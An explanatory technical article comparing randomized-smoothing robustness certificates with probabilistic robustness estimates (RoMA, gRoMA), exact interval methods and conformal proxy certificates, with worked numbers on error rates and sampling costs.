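# When a high-probability robustness guarantee can replace a deterministic one

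## What does a randomized-smoothing certificate promise, and how can it be wrong?

A robustness certificate guarantees that no small change to a particular input can alter a neural network's prediction for it. Researchers began to look for such guarantees after 2013, when two groups independently found that trained classifiers are easy to mislead. Adding the right faint pattern to a photograph that a network labels correctly will often change the label, although a person sees no difference. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, reproduce a well-known case in which a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon. They call the altered input an adversarial example, and define it as an input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of the original x and receives a different label.

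Testing does little to rule out such inputs. Adversarial patterns take little computation to find but, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, they rarely turn up by chance. A network can therefore pass a very long run of tests with random disturbances and still have an adversarial example right beside the input. Training on known attacks helps, but it doesn't prove that the network can resist unknown ones, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certificate covers every perturbation up to its stated size, including those nobody has thought of.

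Some certificates are mathematical proofs. Others rely on random sampling and have a stated chance of error, usually 0.1 percent. Whether a sampled certificate is good enough for arguing that an aircraft, a car or a medical device is safe depends a good deal on which step the 0.1 percent applies to.

### Distances and proofs

Calling a change to an image "small" requires a way to measure it. Most work on sampled certificates uses the L2, or straight-line, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by the whole range of 255 brightness levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand by 8. The measure suits faint, spread-out noise, but a sticker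 that shifts a thousand pixel values by half their range is at a distance of almost 16, far beyond what these methods certify.

A deterministic certificate is a proof, with no sampling in it, that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance. Three families of method produce one:

- Solver-based methods encode the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints and search it exhaustively for a counterexample.
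- Bound-propagation methods push a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer, keeping an outer estimate of the values that could occur. If the winning label's lowest possible score still beats every rival's highest, the answer cannot change. The cheapest version, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), uses plain interval arithmetic.
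- Lipschitz methods build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate as the input moves. The winner's lead, divided by that rate and a small constant, is then a distance within which no rival can catch up.

The exhaustive search is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice the computation it needs grows very rapidly with network size. Faster methods avoid this by being conservative. They may fail to certify a robust input, but they do not certify a fragile one, except through rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, deterministic methods have no false positives, while probabilistic methods, which rely on sampling, have them with a small probability.

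Neither a deterministic nor a high-probability certificate shows that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate makes a prediction stable, and that if a network is confidently wrong at an input and certified there, it will stay confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### The smoothed classifier and its theorem

According to Cohen and colleagues, no deterministic method in 2019 worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They instead certified a different classifier, called the smoothed classifier, which can be built from any network. The original network is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier gives an image the label that the base classifier is most likely to return when independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

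The smoothed classifier is a deterministic function, like the base classifier, and has one fixed answer for each image. But nobody can evaluate it exactly, because that would require averaging a large neural network's output over every possible noise pattern.

Let p be the probability that the base classifier, shown a noisy copy of the image, returns the most likely label, and let q be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation whose L2 size is below

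R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the centre. A share of 0.5 gives 0, 0.841 gives 1 and 0.977 gives 2. Since q is at most 1 − p, we can replace it with 1 − p, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where R is the certified radius.

The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with what we know. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud centred on it, and if an attacker shifts the image, the cloud shifts too. We know only that the base classifier returns the winning label on a share p of the original cloud. Among all the classifiers that fit this fact, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, identifies the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the shift,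 with the winning label on the side the cloud moves away from. For this classifier, a shift of size d leaves the winning label with a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the votes, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The share stays above one half exactly as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The noise serves only to define the smoothed classifier. As *RRISE* (2026) says, the guarantee holds for any perturbation inside the radius, including one designed by an attacker with full knowledge of the network. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier's architecture or size. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger ball can be certified from p and q alone. Brau and colleagues restate the result as a Lipschitz bound, which brings smoothing close to the deterministic methods. For any base classifier, applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a label gives a function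 that changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as the input moves. If p were known exactly, the certificate would be as deterministic as any other.

### Where chance comes in

Nobody knows the exact value of p. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the theorem "population-level" because it is stated in terms of true probabilities, which an experimenter can only estimate. Cohen and colleagues estimate them with a procedure they call CERTIFY.

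1. Run a small number of noisy copies of the image (they used 100) through the base classifier, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run a large number of fresh noisy copies (they used 100,000) and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that holds with high confidence.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no certificate.

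The second batch has to be fresh because reusing the votes that helped pick the candidate label would bias the estimate of its probability upward. If the first batch picks the wrong label, the procedure usually abstains, since a label that isn't the most likely one under noise will seldom have a lower bound above one half.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934. The number of votes for the candidate follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated flips of a coin with unknown probability p of heads. The method discards every value of p for which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α or less. The lower bound is the smallest remaining value. For any true p, the chance that the method gives a bound above p is at most α.

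The certification error α is an upper bound on the chance that the sampling behind one certificate leads to a false guarantee. Cohen and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise draws, if CERTIFY returns a label and a radius, the smoothed classifier gives that label everywhere within the radius. Standard practice is to use α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, according to Voráček (2024) in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. Lowering α requires more samples, and therefore more computing time, or a smaller radius. Rosenfeld (2020) notes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that a 100 percent guarantee would take infinitely many samples.

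The chance that a certificate is wrong comes from estimating a probability by sampling, so smoothing methods that avoid sampling give deterministic certificates. Voráček mentions one, de-randomized smoothing, whose noise takes only a small set of values, so a computer can average over all of them exactly. Rosenfeld describes another, for a linear model whose training labels an attacker might have flipped, in which a formula bounds the probability directly. No such shortcut is in common use for large image networks under Gaussian noise, so their certificates still rely on sampling.

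When certification fails at the chosen confidence, the method abstains and there is no radius to report. *Robust Privacy* (2026) warns that leaving out these cases would overstate the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues count abstentions against the method in their "approximate certified accuracy", which is the share of test images that CERTIFY labels correctly, without abstaining, at a given radius.

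### A worked case

If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies vote for one label, the raw share is 0.99. With α = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the label's true probability p is 0.98899, because a label with that probability would get 99,000 or more votes only once in a thousand repetitions. The inverse normal function turns 0.98899 into 2.290 standard deviations, and multiplying by σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 1.145.

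If the true share were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163. Guarding against an unlucky sample reduces the radius by 0.018, or about 1.5 percent. An L2 distance of 1.145 is enough to change a thousand pixel values by about 9 brightness levels each, or all 150,528 values of a colour image 224 pixels square by about three quarters of a level each.

The radius shrinks quickly as the number of votes falls. With 90,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. A candidate with 50,400 votes has a majority but gets no certificate, because at this α it needs roughly 50,490 votes for the lower bound to exceed one half.

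### When the lower bound fails

If the noise draw was a lucky one and the bound of 0.98899 is too high, the radius of 1.145 is larger than the theorem supports, but the certificate may still be true. It is false only if some perturbation within that radius changes the smoothed classifier's answer. For that to happen, the base classifier would also have to behave much like the worst case in the proof, with a nearly flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation.

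Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example of how far a classifier can be from that worst case. The input is a single number, and the base classifier answers "minus" in a band around zero and "plus" everywhere else. The band is wide enough to contain just under half of the noise added at zero. The smoothed classifier answers "plus" at zero and at every other point, because moving away from zero can only reduce the share of noise that falls in the band. It is therefore robust at any distance. But the theorem uses only the vote share, so its radius must also hold for a classifier with a flat boundary. That radius becomes arbitrarily close to zero as the share of noise in the band approaches half. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines this gap as the difference between the certificate that noisy queries can support and the perfect certificate for the classifier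 in use.

There is no slack when the base classifier is linear with two classes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula then gives the exact distance to the boundary, and that some perturbation just beyond it always succeeds, so every overestimate of p yields a false certificate. A deep network probably has some slack, but the sampled votes do not show how much, so it would be rash to rely on it for a given input. α is best read as a ceiling on the chance of a false certificate, and the actual chance is likely to be lower by an unknown amount.

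A second reason to expect a lower figure is that the Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative. With 100,000 samples, only 100,001 vote counts are possible, so the bound's error rate equals α for only a limited set of values of p and is lower for the rest. Voráček shows that the bound cannot err when p is very close to 1. For α = 0.001, this happens when p is above about 0.99993, because even a unanimous vote then gives a lower bound below p.

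If the bound fails, the certified radius will almost certainly be only slightly too large. In the worked case, if the true p were 0.9885, the chance of collecting 99,000 votes would be less than one in 100,000, and the theorem would still support a radius of 1.137 instead of 1.145. Even with the worst possible base classifier, the answer could change only in a thin shell at the edge of the certified ball, where the certified label would still get more than 49 percent of the votes. These calculations assume that the random sampling works correctly, so they don't cover a faulty noise generator or faulty code.

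### The vote at run time

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which a deployed system cannot run. The system instead takes a majority vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input, which adds its own error. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this vote as an approximation to the ideal classifier.

Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure, PREDICT, runs n noisy copies of the input through the base classifier, takes the two labels with the most votes, and tests whether the split between them could plausibly have come from tossing a fair coin. If the test rejects that hypothesis at level α, PREDICT returns the label with more votes; otherwise it abstains. They prove that the run-time prediction error, the chance of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's, is at most α. This α is set separately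 from the one in CERTIFY, and PREDICT draws fresh noise for every query.

PREDICT is the part that a system could run live, since it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies in the experiments, while CERTIFY took 110 seconds. With σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 100 copies, PREDICT was right on 65 percent of test images, wrong on 23 percent, and abstained on 12 percent. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1 percent. To the nearest percent, PREDICT never disagreed with a reference vote of 100,000 copies. The smoothed classifier itself gets the 23 percent wrong, and that share is far larger than the 0.1 percent sampling error that α allows.

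An attacker can exploit the difference between the ideal classifier and the sampled vote without breaking any certificate. Inside the certified radius the right label keeps its majority, but near the edge that majority may be too narrow for a small sample to detect. In the worked case, PREDICT with 100 copies and α = 0.001 abstains unless the split is at least 67 to 33. The table gives the worst case the theorem allows at several distances from the original image, assuming the lower bound of 0.98899 holds.

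| L2 distance from the image | Lowest possible vote share of the certified label | Chance that a 100-copy PREDICT answers, in that worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | practically certain |
| 0.75 | 79% | over 99% |
| 1.0 | 61% | about 15% |
| 1.1 | 54% | under 1% |

An adversary who finds such a point can make the system give no answer at a distance that the certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a stated margin over its rivals. In the worked case, a developer who needed answers from 100 copies would do better to quote a radius of 0.75 than 1.145. A missing answer is easier to tolerate in a scanner that refers the image to a radiologist than in a car approaching a junction.

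Thin majorities also make it harder to show that a certificate is false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier claim to have broken smoothing certificates by exploiting rounding errors. The earlier attack appears to have counted any lost majority vote as a success. But near the edge of the certified ball, the ideal classifier's majority may be only 50.1 percent, and a sampled vote will then go the other way nearly half the time by chance. To refute a certificate, an attacker has to show a statistically significant gap in the votes.

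If an attacker moves an input within its certified radius and PREDICT returns a different label, then either the certificate was false or the vote differed from the ideal classifier. With α = 0.001 in both procedures, the chance of this is at most 0.002, the sum of the two error probabilities. The certificate's risk comes from one set of noise samples, drawn when CERTIFY ran, while the vote's risk recurs with every query.

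## Which probability is a "high-probability guarantee" about?

The 0.1 percent in a smoothing certificate is the chance that the certifier draws misleading noise. Other methods with similar names give a percentage close to 100 that refers instead to the random disturbances that might reach one input, the inputs a system will receive in future, or the system's hours of operation. Four such claims are in use. In the formulas below, f is a network, g is the smoothed classifier built from it, x is an input, and x′ is an altered copy of x.

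| Claim | Formula | What varies by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate with certification error α | Pr[certifier issues radius R, yet some x′ within R has g(x′) ≠ g(x)] ≤ α | The noise that the certifier draws |
| Probabilistic robustness | Pr[f(x′) ≠ f(x)] ≤ η, for x′ drawn at random near x | The disturbance |
| Marginal guarantee | Pr[certifier approves x′, yet f(x′) ≠ f(x)] ≤ τ, for the worst x′ near x | The input x, the calibration data and the noise |
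| Failure rate | Expected dangerous failures per hour ≤ λ | Everything that happens in operation |

If an unlucky noise draw made a smoothing certificate wrong, certifying the input again with fresh noise would very probably give a correct radius. A probabilistic robustness of 99.9 percent, by contrast, means that one random disturbance in a thousand changes the answer, and those disturbances will still change it however often someone repeats the measurement.

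A failure rate needs information that none of the other claims contains. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate for regulators in *Bounding the Black Box*. They write the total risk as a sum over operating conditions, ω₁ × Pr(failure in condition 1) + ω₂ × Pr(failure in condition 2) and so on, where each weight ω is how often the condition arises. For an emergency-braking camera, their conditions are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. A robustness score can at best supply one of the conditional probabilities. It doesn't measure how often the lens gets scratched, or whether a wrong label in that condition would lead to a crash.

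### A network that random noise almost never fools

The gap between probabilistic robustness and resistance to an adversary can be very large. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Suppose a disturbance can change each value by up to 0.04, and the network changes its answer whenever the image's average brightness rises by 0.004 or more.

An adversary succeeds every time by adding 0.004 to every value, which is a tenth of the permitted change. A random disturbance raises some values and lowers others, and these changes nearly cancel, so the average moves by a standard deviation of only 0.04/√(3 × 3,072), or about 0.0004. The rise of 0.004 needed to change the answer is 9.6 standard deviations away, so a random disturbance changes the answer less than once in 10²¹ tries. This network would therefore pass any probabilistic test anyone is likely to set,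 even though every competent attack succeeds against it.

Randomized smoothing also relies on random noise, but it exposes the weakness. With σ = 0.5, the network keeps its answer on about 67 percent of noisy copies, and the smoothing theorem converts that share into a certified radius of 0.22, which matches the L2 size of the adversary's change (0.004 × √3,072). A probabilistic robustness score is only the share of noisy copies on which the answer holds, while smoothing uses that share in a theorem about the worst possible shift.

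### How RoMA estimates the share

The obvious way to measure probabilistic robustness is to try many random disturbances and count the failures. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, reject this because adversarial inputs are so sparse that a count would need far too many samples. Their method, whose name stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, infers the rare failures from the common cases:

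1. Draw random disturbances of the input, 1,000 in most of their experiments, and run each one through the network.
2. Record the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Check with the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the ends of a distribution, whether these scores follow a normal curve. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score s with (s^k − 1)/k for a power k chosen to make the distribution more bell-shaped, and test again. If the second test fails too, stop without a result.
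4. Compute the mean and standard deviation, and read off the normal curve what share of scores would exceed a threshold, such as 60 percent confidence.

Levy and Katz use a threshold because they count only confident mistakes, and they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. For one image, the wrong-label scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly 4 percent of the curve lay beyond it, so the robustness score was about 96 percent.

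The raw scores passed the normality test for only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. With the transformation added, the method produced a result for 82 percent of queries in one experiment and 90 percent in another. The estimated chance of a confident mistake differed between categories, from 2.9 percent for cats to 0.6 percent for trucks. Levy and Katz suggest that a regulator could ask for a higher score on stop signs than on parking signs.

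RoMA's successor, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), scores whole categories instead of single images. It runs RoMA on a sample of images from one category, 100 in the experiment, and averages the scores. In this version, an image's score is the chance that a disturbance shifts the network's confidence in the label by less than a set amount. gRoMA bounds the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent values that lie within a known range. On a network of about 800,000 parameters, the category scores ranged from 99.52 to 99.91 percent, and for every category the calculated chance that the score was off by more than 5 percentage points was below 0.16 percent.

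### Is a fitted tail a bound?

The normality test does not seem to guarantee the soundness of Levy and Katz's scores, although they write that it does. A test of fit can detect a departure from the normal curve, but passing it doesn't prove that there is none, and 1,000 samples contain almost no information about events much rarer than one in a thousand. Suppose the network is confidently wrong throughout a region that makes up one part in 100,000 of the permitted disturbances. A sample of 1,000 would miss that region 99 times out of 100. The test would then detect nothing unusual, and the fitted curve might well put the failure probability at one in a billion.

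The fit is also likely to be worst in the tail, where the method relies on it. Confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, while a normal distribution is unbounded, so the scores are never exactly normal, with or without the transformation. An approximation that is excellent near the middle can be wrong by a large factor in the tail. Step 4 also treats the sample's mean and standard deviation as the true ones, without the safety margin that the Clopper–Pearson bound provides in smoothing.

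Counting failures gives a valid but weak bound. If 1,000 random disturbances produce no failure, the failure probability is below 0.69 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a million at the same confidence takes about 6.9 million samples without a failure. RoMA reports smaller numbers from fewer samples because it assumes the shape of the curve, so its output is better described as an estimate, though possibly a good one.

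*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checks RoMA's estimates against an exact method called Exact Count, which cuts the input region into smaller and smaller pieces until each is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, then adds up their volumes. On six small synthetic networks, the two methods agreed to within one percentage point. RoMA underestimated the failure share on four of the six, in one case giving 9.6 percent when the true value was 10.6 percent.

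The true failure rates of these six networks ranged from 10.6 to 95.4 percent, so the comparison tests RoMA where failures are common and plain counting would have worked just as well. It can't show how RoMA performs when the failure rate is one in a million. The same experiments included five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with about 300 neurons. RoMA returned robustness scores between 97.2 and 99.2 percent in 10 to 15 minutes, but Exact Count reached its 24-hour limit on all five, so there are no exact values to compare them with. Levy and Perl still describe the agreement within one percent as if it extended to ACAS Xu.

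In another of the 2025 experiments, Levy and colleagues simulated typing errors to test two language models that classify film reviews. The robustness scores were not normally distributed, even after the transformation. Sampling gave scores of 94.44 and 93.94 percent. There were few enough possible typing errors to test them all, which gave 94.61 and 93.84 percent. They conclude that the scores may still help in choosing between models. Levy and Perl accept that the formal assurance is lost without normality, and suggest redefining the set of disturbances until the scores are normally distributed. A developer who follows this advice would be choosing which faults to certify against by whether their scores are normally distributed.

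gRoMA's error bound has a similar weakness. Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that an average of n values is off by t or more at no more than 2 × exp(−2nt²/w²), where w is the width of the range in which the values must lie. Robustness scores are certain to lie between 0 and 1, so w = 1, and with 100 images and a 5-point tolerance the formula gives 1.2, which rules out nothing. The published figures come from a narrower range of five estimated standard deviations on either side of the mean, which again assumes a normal curve. That assumption looks doubtful for scores with a ceiling of 100 percent. In the 2021 RoMA experiments, on a different network, the cat images averaged 97.1 percent with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the ceiling was only a third of a standard deviation above the mean. Most cats must have scored near 100 and a few very much lower. Even with a correct range,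 the inequality covers only the choice of images and takes each image's RoMA score as exact.

### Proving the range instead

Researchers can also bound probabilistic robustness by proof. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute an interval certain to contain the probability that a network's output is safe when its input is subject to Gaussian noise.

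Their program divides the space of inputs into boxes and uses a formula to compute the probability that the noisy input lands in each one. For each box, it uses CROWN, a bound-propagation tool, to try to prove that all the inputs lead to safe outputs, or that all lead to unsafe ones. When it can prove neither, it splits the box into smaller boxes, always taking the most probable undecided box next. If the boxes proven safe hold 97 percent of the probability and those proven unsafe hold 1 percent, the true probability of a safe output is between 97 and 99 percent. The program stops once the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen limit.

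This method uses random sampling only to help the program decide where to cut. The program samples points near the border between safe and unsafe outputs and fits a decision tree to them, so that the cuts follow the border. Unlucky samples lead to badly placed cuts and a longer run, but the interval is still correct. The starting region can also leave out a small part of the noise's range, for example 0.001 percent of the probability. The program counts this part as neither safe nor unsafe, so the interval is slightly wider but still correct.

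The guaranteed interval is hard to compute for large networks because the number of boxes tends to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Li and colleagues tested ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, which take only a handful of inputs, while an image classifier takes thousands. CROWN also needs the network's weights, whereas RoMA needs only its outputs. The guaranteed interval is clearly the better evidence for a small controller, but for a large image network the realistic choice at present is between a fitted estimate and a count.

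Even a proven interval applies only to random disturbances. In the brightness example, the interval would run from just under 1 to 1, but the adversary would still succeed.

### The case for counting only natural faults

Levy and Katz acknowledge that their score does not cover attackers. They are concerned with unintended faults, such as a scratched camera lens or a disrupted data link, and argue that an aircraft system in wide use over many years is much more likely to meet these than a deliberately crafted input. They compare networks to jet engines, which are known to fail occasionally. Manufacturers therefore calculate an engine's mean time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole aircraft. No engine could meet a standard that forbade every possible failure, so Levy and Katz think worst-case methods may be a poor basis for certifying networks.

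Others have made similar arguments. Levy and Katz cite Mangal, Nori and Orso's (2019) probabilistic approach as a forerunner, but criticise its sampling technique because a few heavily weighted samples can distort the estimate. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, calls probabilistic verification a more natural fit for learned models than formal proof because the models are themselves uncertain, but notes that it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

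The argument is good when nobody has both a motive and a way to tamper with the input. Under independent random noise, the brightness network would fail on fewer than one in 10²¹ inputs, and refusing to approve it over a pattern that never arises would be wasteful. But natural disturbances are not the same as independent random noise. Levy and Katz draw disturbances uniformly by default, which treats each pixel as varying on its own. A scratch affects neighbouring pixels together, and a drift in camera exposure brightens all of them at once, which is exactly the change that defeats the network in the example, with no adversary involved. *Science of Safe AI* similarly objects that attacks in the research literature are mostly limited to small changes in pixel values, while real images suffer from rain and fog.

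RoMA accepts any distribution of disturbances, so a developer could give it a realistic one. The score would then be only as good as the developer's knowledge of which faults occur and how often, including rare faults that affect many pixels together. The case for probabilistic robustness depends on this knowledge, which requires evidence from the field because sampling around a test image cannot supply it. A worst-case certificate doesn't need this knowledge for changes inside its radius, although an exposure drift large enough to matter may well fall outside that radius.

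### Proxy certificates and the average input

A marginal guarantee holds against the worst-case adversary, but not for each particular input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use one to save computation. They argue that running the full smoothing procedure on every input is wasteful because most inputs a deployed system receives are not under attack. Their proxy certificate replaces the full procedure with a check that takes little computation, and limits how often the check approves an input whose answer an attacker has changed.

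The limit comes from conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses sample data to set a threshold so that the average loss on new data from the same source stays below a chosen level.

1. Collect a calibration set of a few hundred unlabelled inputs, between 200 and 500 in the experiments, and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. Add noise once to each input that smoothing failed to certify, and record the network's confidence in the label. Only these inputs can lead to a false approval.
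3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold for which (1 + m)/(n + 1) is at most τ′, where n is the size of the calibration set and m is the number of uncertified inputs that would pass the threshold.
4. In operation, take the label from a majority vote over 50 noisy copies, run one more noisy copy, and approve the input if the network's confidence in that label is above the threshold.

Here τ′ is the tolerance τ, reduced to allow for an attacker who moves the input by a distance r. The formula is τ′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ), the same shift that gives smoothing its certified radius. With τ = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, τ′ is 0.027, so at most 12 uncertified inputs out of 500 may pass. Zargarbashi and colleagues call their tolerance α, but it is fifty times the certification error of the smoothing they build on, which they ran at 99.9 percent confidence, an error of 0.001.

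At these settings on ImageNet, the proxy certified 56.11 percent of inputs, against 70.06 percent for full smoothing. The certification step took one pass through the network instead of 1,950. Including the 50 passes for the label, the total fell from 2,000 to 51, about 39 times fewer. The share of inputs both certified and correctly labelled was 48.5 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for the best deterministic method they list at about the same radius. They warn against concluding from this that the proxy is better, because the deterministic guarantee holds for each individual input and the 41.2 percent figure comes from a different network.

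The saving shrinks quickly as the radius grows. At r = 0.5, the proxy certified 29 percent of inputs, while smoothing certified 54.7 percent. At r = 0.75, the reduced tolerance is about 0.0008. The formula in step 3 gives at least 1/(n + 1) even when no uncertified input passes, so approving anything requires at least about 1,200 calibration inputs, and 500 is too few. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input reaches this radius. It certified 39 percent of inputs on a larger network, where smoothing certified 60 percent.

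A developer can also use the proxy as a first filter and run the full certificate only on inputs that it rejects. This raised the share of inputs counted as certified to 72.35 percent, with an average of 779 passes for the certification step. Smoothing alone certified 70.06 percent. The other 2.29 percent are inputs that the proxy approved and smoothing would not have. They have no certificate, and an attacker may be able to change the answer for some of them.

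The 5 percent tolerance is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 56 percent of inputs, up to 8.9 percent of its approvals could be false, and at r = 0.5 up to 17 percent could be. The measured false approvals were much lower, at 2.29 percent and 0.26 percent of all inputs. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so the rate can exceed 5 percent for an unlucky set. The vision transformer in the experiments had a measured rate of 5.79 percent at radius zero.

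The average can also hide a group of inputs for which the guarantee fails completely. Suppose 2 percent of the images a road camera receives show ambulances, and the proxy approves all of them even though an attacker can change the answer on every one. If the proxy makes no mistakes on other images, the rate of false approvals is 2 percent, which is within a 5 percent tolerance, but an attacker who targets only ambulances succeeds every time. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk can exceed the tolerance in rare classes, and they assume that the attacker has no control over which clean inputs arrive.

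Calibrating each class separately would help with classes the developer has thought of. With the settings above, each class would need at least 36 calibration inputs before the proxy could approve any of its members, and collecting them might take a long time for a rare class. An unforeseen group, such as ambulances at night in the rain, would have no calibration set of its own, so its failures would again be hidden in an average. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for work that can tolerate a bounded share of errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which requests to send to the full certificate.

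## How small can the certification error be made, and at what cost?

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even the usual certification error of 0.1 percent makes smoothing "unsuitable for security-critical applications where certification guarantees must be absolute". They add that lowering the error takes significantly more noisy copies, and smoothing already needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network for each image. They say this computation has confined most experiments to 1,000 test images or fewer. Their own deterministic method uses a Lipschitz network of up to two billion parameters and can certify an image from a single pass.

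Smoothing by definition cannot provide an "absolute" guarantee if that means an error of exactly zero. But the 0.1 percent error is only a convention, and it is more useful to ask how quickly the required computation grows as a developer lowers α.

### The price of a smaller α

The simplest case is a unanimous vote. If a label's true probability under noise is p, then n noisy copies all return it with probability pⁿ. Setting this probability equal to α gives the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, α^(1/n), and a certified radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). A unanimous vote gives the highest possible lower bound, so this is the largest radius that n copies can certify, even for a network that gives the same answer to every input. This limit is why the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues plot drops abruptly to zero at a certain radius.

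When n is large, α^(1/n) is very close to 1 − ln(1/α)/n. Its value depends on α and n only through that ratio, so keeping the same radius at a smaller α means increasing n in proportion to ln(1/α), which is 6.9 at an α of 10⁻³, 13.8 at 10⁻⁶ and 20.7 at 10⁻⁹. A developer who starts with 100,000 copies at 10⁻³ therefore needs another 100,000 for each further thousandfold reduction in α.

The table shows the cost for a unanimous vote and for the earlier example, where σ is 0.5 and 99 percent of the copies agree. Cryptographers conventionally treat the smallest error in the table, 2⁻¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10⁻³⁹), as negligible.

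| α | Radius if all 100,000 copies agree | Copies needed to keep 3.81σ | Radius if 99,000 of 100,000 agree | Copies needed to keep 1.145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.81σ | 100,000 | 1.145 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.53σ | 300,000 | 1.128 | about 370,000 |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 3.13σ | about 1.28 million | 1.089 | about 1.8 million |

A developer can lower the certification error α without using more copies by accepting a smaller radius. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from 10⁻³ to 2⁻¹²⁸ reduces the radius by 18 percent when the vote is unanimous, but by less than 5 percent in the worked case, where the 1,000 dissenting votes already limit the radius. Voráček gives the general rule that the uncertainty in p scales as √(p(1 − p) ln(1/α)/n) when the vote is divided and as ln(1/α)/n when it is nearly unanimous. In both cases, keeping the uncertainty constant requires n to grow roughly in proportion to ln(1/α).

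Lowering α from 10⁻³ to 2⁻¹²⁸ reduces the certified radius more for some inputs than for others. To certify a radius of 3σ from 100,000 copies, an input can have up to 100 dissenting votes at the larger α but only 15 at the smaller. The share of votes that a label needs for any certificate rises from 50.5 percent to about 52.1 percent. Few inputs seem to have vote counts between these thresholds. When Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet with 100,000 copies, certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it.

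In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues report that their largest network certifies the correct label at an L2 distance of 1 for 22.4 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 14.2 percent for the best earlier Lipschitz network they list. Cohen and colleagues reached 37 percent with smoothing in 2019, although they tested only 500 images, so the figure is uncertain by a few points. With their σ of 0.5, certifying that distance requires 97.9 percent of the votes at an error of 10⁻³ and 98.3 percent at 2⁻¹²⁸. Reducing the error that far would erase smoothing's lead only if about 15 percent of all test images had vote shares between those two figures, which is hard to believe. Hu and colleagues certify 41.2 percent at a distance of 0.14, while smoothing had already certified 49 percent at the larger distance of 0.5.

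The number of noisy copies needed grows slowly as the certification error shrinks. Reducing the error a millionfold only triples the number of copies. At an error of 2⁻¹²⁸, a bug in the certification code is far more likely than an unlucky draw of noise.

### Rare failures cost much more

In the earlier example of counting failures under random disturbances, lowering the certified failure fraction takes many more extra trials than lowering the certification error by the same factor. If n independent trials pass without a failure, a developer can claim a failure fraction below p at certification error α once (1 − p)ⁿ is at most α, which takes about ln(1/α)/p trials. The number of trials therefore grows logarithmically with 1/α but linearly with 1/p.

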